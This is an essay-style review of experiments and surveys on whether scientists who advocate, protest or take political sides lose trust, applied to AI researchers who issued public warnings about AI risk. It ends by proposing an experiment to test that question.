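Scientists can also be viewed less favourably when they are open about their values. In *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017), 494 Americans read a slide by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In different versions, Spence concluded that the chemical was harmful or harmless, and either mentioned no values or expressed a preference for economic growth or public health. On a seven-point scale of how favourably people saw him, Spence scored 0.75 points lower when he mentioned growth, and 0.31 lower when he mentioned public health, than when he mentioned no values.

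However, the loss of trust could disappear when Spence's conclusion went against his values. Among participants who preferred growth, a pro-growth Spence who found the chemical harmless lost 0.82 points, while one who found it harmful lost nothing. Participants who preferred public health rated him lower in both cases. A scientist who speaks against their own side may therefore keep that side's trust without winning over the other side. For this reason, people who like AI might believe Hinton, who spent his career developing neural networks.

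Giving a warning did not lower Spence's ratings either. Participants rated him about a point higher when he found the chemical harmful than when he found it harmless. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory because they recruited a fairly young and liberal group online and had few people in each comparison.

### Marching and getting arrested

For *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans one of six versions of a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protesters either marched legally or staged a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions no individual scientist appeared, while in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed or joined the protest.

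Fraser's involvement made no detectable difference to trust in environmental scientists. The data were about 38 times as likely if his involvement had no effect on this trust as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 38). For trust in Fraser himself, the Bayes factor was only 1.85, which is very weak evidence of no effect, and average trust tended to be higher when he joined the protest. Republicans reacted to him no differently from Democrats.

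Fraser's involvement also did not reduce support for drilling or increase donations to environmental groups. Many participants may hardly have noticed him, since only 29% of those who read about him mentioned that a scientist was involved when they summarised the article.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments that did find some loss of credibility. In it, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and agreed with both scientists about equally.

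The second experiment, with 636 Americans, featured a more disruptive activist scientist, who organised street protests and had recently been arrested while trying to block a train. The other scientist taught, organised a lecture series and answered questions from students and colleagues. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the teacher's. They also trusted other scientists in the same field less after reading about the activist (5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52).

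Thürmer and colleagues describe the losses from activism as small but reliable. That fits the first experiment and the loss to the field, but the arrested scientist's loss was more than half a standard deviation, which is medium-sized by the usual standards. This loss was smaller among people on the left and people who trusted science, so it was largest among people who were already hard to persuade. Even so, the activist's average rating was well above the middle of the scale.

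### Whom did participants compare the activist with?

The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD) where they are available.

| Experiment | Scientist who spoke out | Comparison | Trust in the scientist | Trust in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | Recommends climate policies | The same scientist reports a finding | Slight loss for nuclear plants only | No change |
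| Beall and colleagues, 2017 | Proposes legislation on one of four topics | The same scientist describes the dangers | Loss of about 0.3 SD for compulsory flu shots; gains of about 0.2 SD for three proposals | Not measured |
| Dablander and colleagues, 2025 | Joins a protest | Endorses it; for the field, also an article without Fraser | No clear difference | No change |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Attends rallies | Gives interviews and lectures | Competence down 0.15 SD | Not measured |
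| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Arrested at a blockade | Teaches and does research | Expertise down 0.63 SD, credibility of findings down 0.54 SD | Down 0.25 SD |

Dablander and colleagues could not ask about Fraser in the versions where he didn't appear, so they compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, both of whom had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who had not taken a side. The two results could both be right if people trust a scientist less for taking a side, and joining a protest lowers that trust little further.

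Thürmer and colleagues give the same explanation for why their result conflicts with Friedman (2024), an earlier experiment on students that found an arrested scientist no less credible than other scientists. They reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist, and their participants gave him a similar rating to the students' (6.7 and 6.1). They attribute the different result to their adding a scientist who was not an activist, whom participants rated 8.15. But elsewhere in their paper they say Friedman's study included a scientist who only taught, and Dablander and colleagues say the same. If it did, the comparison group can't explain the difference, and the students' left-leaning politics may be a better explanation.

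The lower trust in the field that Thürmer and colleagues found after the activist's profile may mean that the teacher's profile raised trust, not that the activist's lowered it. The teacher was an unusually attractive example of the profession, who "openly answers questions" and provides evidence. A third group that read no profile would have shown which happened. Dablander and colleagues did include a group that read nothing about Fraser, and they found no loss of trust in environmental scientists. Thürmer and colleagues' participants also read and rated both profiles in turn, which made the contrast hard to miss, whereas Dablander's participants each read one article.

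The first experiment has a different problem. The activist wrote that they saw no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist promised to speak "as a neutral expert". Participants were therefore also reacting to one scientist admitting partiality and the other promising neutrality, and signing an open letter involves neither.

The experiments on advocacy resemble the AI letters more closely than the experiments on arrests do. Dablander and colleagues also cite a study of scientists' collective climate advocacy (Cologna and colleagues, 2024) as one that found no loss of credibility. Collective advocacy is more like an open letter than one person's opinion piece is.

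### Taking a party's side

Speaking out seems riskier for scientists when people see them as joining one political side. In April 2017, soon after Donald Trump first took office, scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in Washington and many other cities. Matthew Motta (2018) surveyed Americans shortly before and after it. Liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative, but attitudes to scientific research did not polarise in the same way. Motta had no unexposed group for comparison, because the whole country was exposed to the march and to any other events that week.

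In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Floyd Zhang (2023) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who read about the design, and asked for its articles on Covid vaccines less often when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates. Nature's editors nonetheless defended making endorsements when the occasion demands them.

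Eleonora Alabrese and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of credibility for individual academics. They showed Americans profiles of fictional academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible. The more partisan the posts were, the less participants trusted the academic and the less they wanted to read the academic's work. The drop was largest among people with opposing views.

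These results don't mean that every scientist who enters politics will divide the public. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the superintelligence statement, so readers would find it hard to assign to one party. An AI scientist who endorses a candidate for promising an AI law would take a risk more like Nature's.

### Do people want scientists to advocate?

Slight majorities in two surveys supported scientists speaking out. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, agreed that scientists should take an active role in policy debates. In a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions by Cologna and colleagues (2025), 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

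People who approve of advocacy in principle may still dislike a particular scientist's proposal, so these surveys can't replace experiments. The surveys do suggest caution about applying American results elsewhere. In the United States, people who trust scientists are much more likely to want them involved in politics, but that link is weaker or reversed in some other countries. Dablander and colleagues also cite research that found activism increased scientists' credibility in some countries and reduced it in none.

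Precise comparisons between countries need even more caution. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed the 68-country data and found that people in different countries may not interpret the trust questions in the same way. When they adjusted for this, 62 countries changed rank, typically by only three places. They did not examine the question about advocacy.

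### How Americans see AI scientists

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly asks a national panel of Americans about scientists. In results it published in 2024, 28% agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general. Only 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the interest of "people like you".

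In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 2024 and 2025. Participants responded to 13 items on five-point scales. Higher scores are more favourable on all the items below.

| Item | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
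| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't create unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists' overall rating did not change significantly between the two years, even as more Americans began using AI. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor rating mainly to fear of unintended consequences, the measure on which AI scientists scored lowest. By 2025, however, AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52).

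People may have been thinking of company employees when they answered the Annenberg questions, which don't distinguish a professor who warns about AI from an engineer who builds it. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, and thought the privately funded ones were more interested in personal gain.

AI scientists have the advantage that the public has not divided over them along political lines. In 2025, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Views of the technology are similarly nonpartisan. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought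 AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Of all respondents, 69.5% expected its use in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. If AI scientists became associated with one party, they would have more trust to lose than climate scientists, whom many conservatives already distrust.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported that 70% of Americans had at least moderate trust in scientists in general to act in their interest, the same as a year earlier. Its researchers asked about vaccine scientists in February 2026 but did not repeat their questions about AI scientists, so there is no comparable figure for AI scientists after the superintelligence statement, the Hugging Face break-in or the warnings of autumn 2026.

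### Why the surveys can't settle it

We would need a measurement of trust in AI scientists from before March 2023 to know whether that year's letters damaged it. The Annenberg panel first rated AI scientists in February 2024, after both letters, and again in February 2025, before the next run of prominent statements began that September. The ratings did not change between the two surveys, but this is weak evidence about the warnings' effect because both surveys fell between the busiest periods of warnings.

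Trust in other scientists was also falling during the missing period. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026), 67% of Americans agreed in February 2023 that scientists are trustworthy, but only 55% did a year later and again in February 2026. Even if AI scientists had lost trust in 2023, the causes might have been the same as for other scientists.

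The item on unintended consequences is also hard to interpret. Participants said whether AI scientists' work "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Someone convinced by Bengio's warnings would probably agree, and so would give AI scientists a lower score because they believed one of them. A lower score on this item could therefore be a sign that the warnings had worked.

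The Wisconsin survey offers weak evidence about whether people defer to the warnings. Eom and colleagues divided respondents by how much authority they gave science as an institution. Among those who gave it the most, 48% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those who gave it the least. If people worried about AI mainly because scientists told them to, the first group should have been the most worried. But people who admire science may also admire technology, and they have heard from optimistic scientists too.

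### An experiment that could

A good experiment would separate the effect of giving a warning from the effect of asking for a policy. Researchers could randomly assign a large national sample to five groups. One would read nothing, and the others would read a text by the same AI scientist:

- an explanation of a research result, with no mention of danger;
- evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe;
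- the same evidence and a request to make the risk a global priority;
- the same evidence and a request for a six-month pause.

If trust were lower after the evidence of danger than after the ordinary research result, the warning would have reduced it. If trust fell further only when the pause was added, the policy would have caused that drop. Comparison with the group that read nothing would show whether the research result had raised trust, a question Thürmer and colleagues could not answer about their teacher.

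Researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 3,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is how much attending rallies lowered scientists' perceived competence. They could also vary whether the scientist works for a university or a company, to test Bourdieu's prediction about independence. But to detect a difference of that size between employers in the effect of speaking out, they would need about four times as many people as for a simple comparison of two groups.

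Participants should rate the scientist, AI researchers and scientists in general separately. A month later, the researchers could show everyone an unrelated factual claim by the same scientist, for example about how often a medical AI makes mistakes, and ask whether they believe it. This would measure credibility more directly than asking people how much they trust someone, and would show whether any loss lasts. The researchers should use several scientists and several wordings, since a result from one text might depend on an unlucky phrase. They should also send some participants repeated warnings over several months.

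Meijuan Zhang's Chinese data could be a starting point, but all her participants read about a risk, so she can't compare trust in a scientist who warns with trust in one who doesn't.

### Credibility with colleagues

Scientists who speak out may worry more about what their colleagues think of them than about what the public thinks. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) analysed interviews from 2018 with 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain, 41 of them natural scientists. Some mainly feared losing the trust of colleagues, whose judgement their careers depend on. One described how a senior researcher had publicly accused a group of scientists of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Others feared being "tarred with the same brush" when a colleague spoke out.

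The interviewees had two main objections to advocacy. They feared that political aims would bias research, or make it look biased, and they disliked scientists who used their authority on subjects outside their expertise. The second objection applies to AI researchers such as Hinton, because forecasting human extinction requires more than knowledge of neural networks. By the interviewees' standard, he should make clear where his expertise ends. Some interviewees thought this might not help, because audiences treat famous scientists as experts even when they claim to speak only as citizens.

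Other interviewees thought silence could also damage a scientist's reputation. One reported that people had treated their silence as support for the other side, and several considered it unethical to know about a serious danger and say nothing. Many younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they had established themselves. If AI researchers feel the same way, that would help explain why the most prominent warnings come from people like Hinton and Bengio, whose reputations are already established.

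Messling and colleagues recorded fears and some unpleasant experiences but did not measure whether advocates' careers suffered. They recruited some participants through others, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are. Colleagues may be more tolerant than scientists expect. Dablander and colleagues cite a global survey in which more scientists agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest, though those who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

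The best-known AI researchers who issued warnings do not appear to have been punished for it. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, about a year and a half after he left Google. Barto, who had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, shared the Turing Award the following spring. However, both prizes rewarded work from decades earlier, and the fact that signing a warning did not disqualify a famous researcher doesn't show that it would be safe for a doctoral student.

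Colleagues can also attack a warning without doubting the science of the person who gave it. In October 2023 LeCun objected to the political effect of warnings by Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark, complaining on Twitter that they were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

Blind review at NeurIPS may limit the damage by making it hard for referees to punish someone for signing a letter. Hiring committees and funders do see names, so any penalty is more likely to appear in their decisions. Researchers could test for one by asking AI professors to assess otherwise identical job applications, half of which mention that the candidate signed the extinction statement. They could also track citations to papers that signatories published before March 2023, alongside citations to similar papers by non-signatories. If the signatories' papers fell behind only after they signed,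 colleagues may have been reacting to the signature, since the papers hadn't changed.
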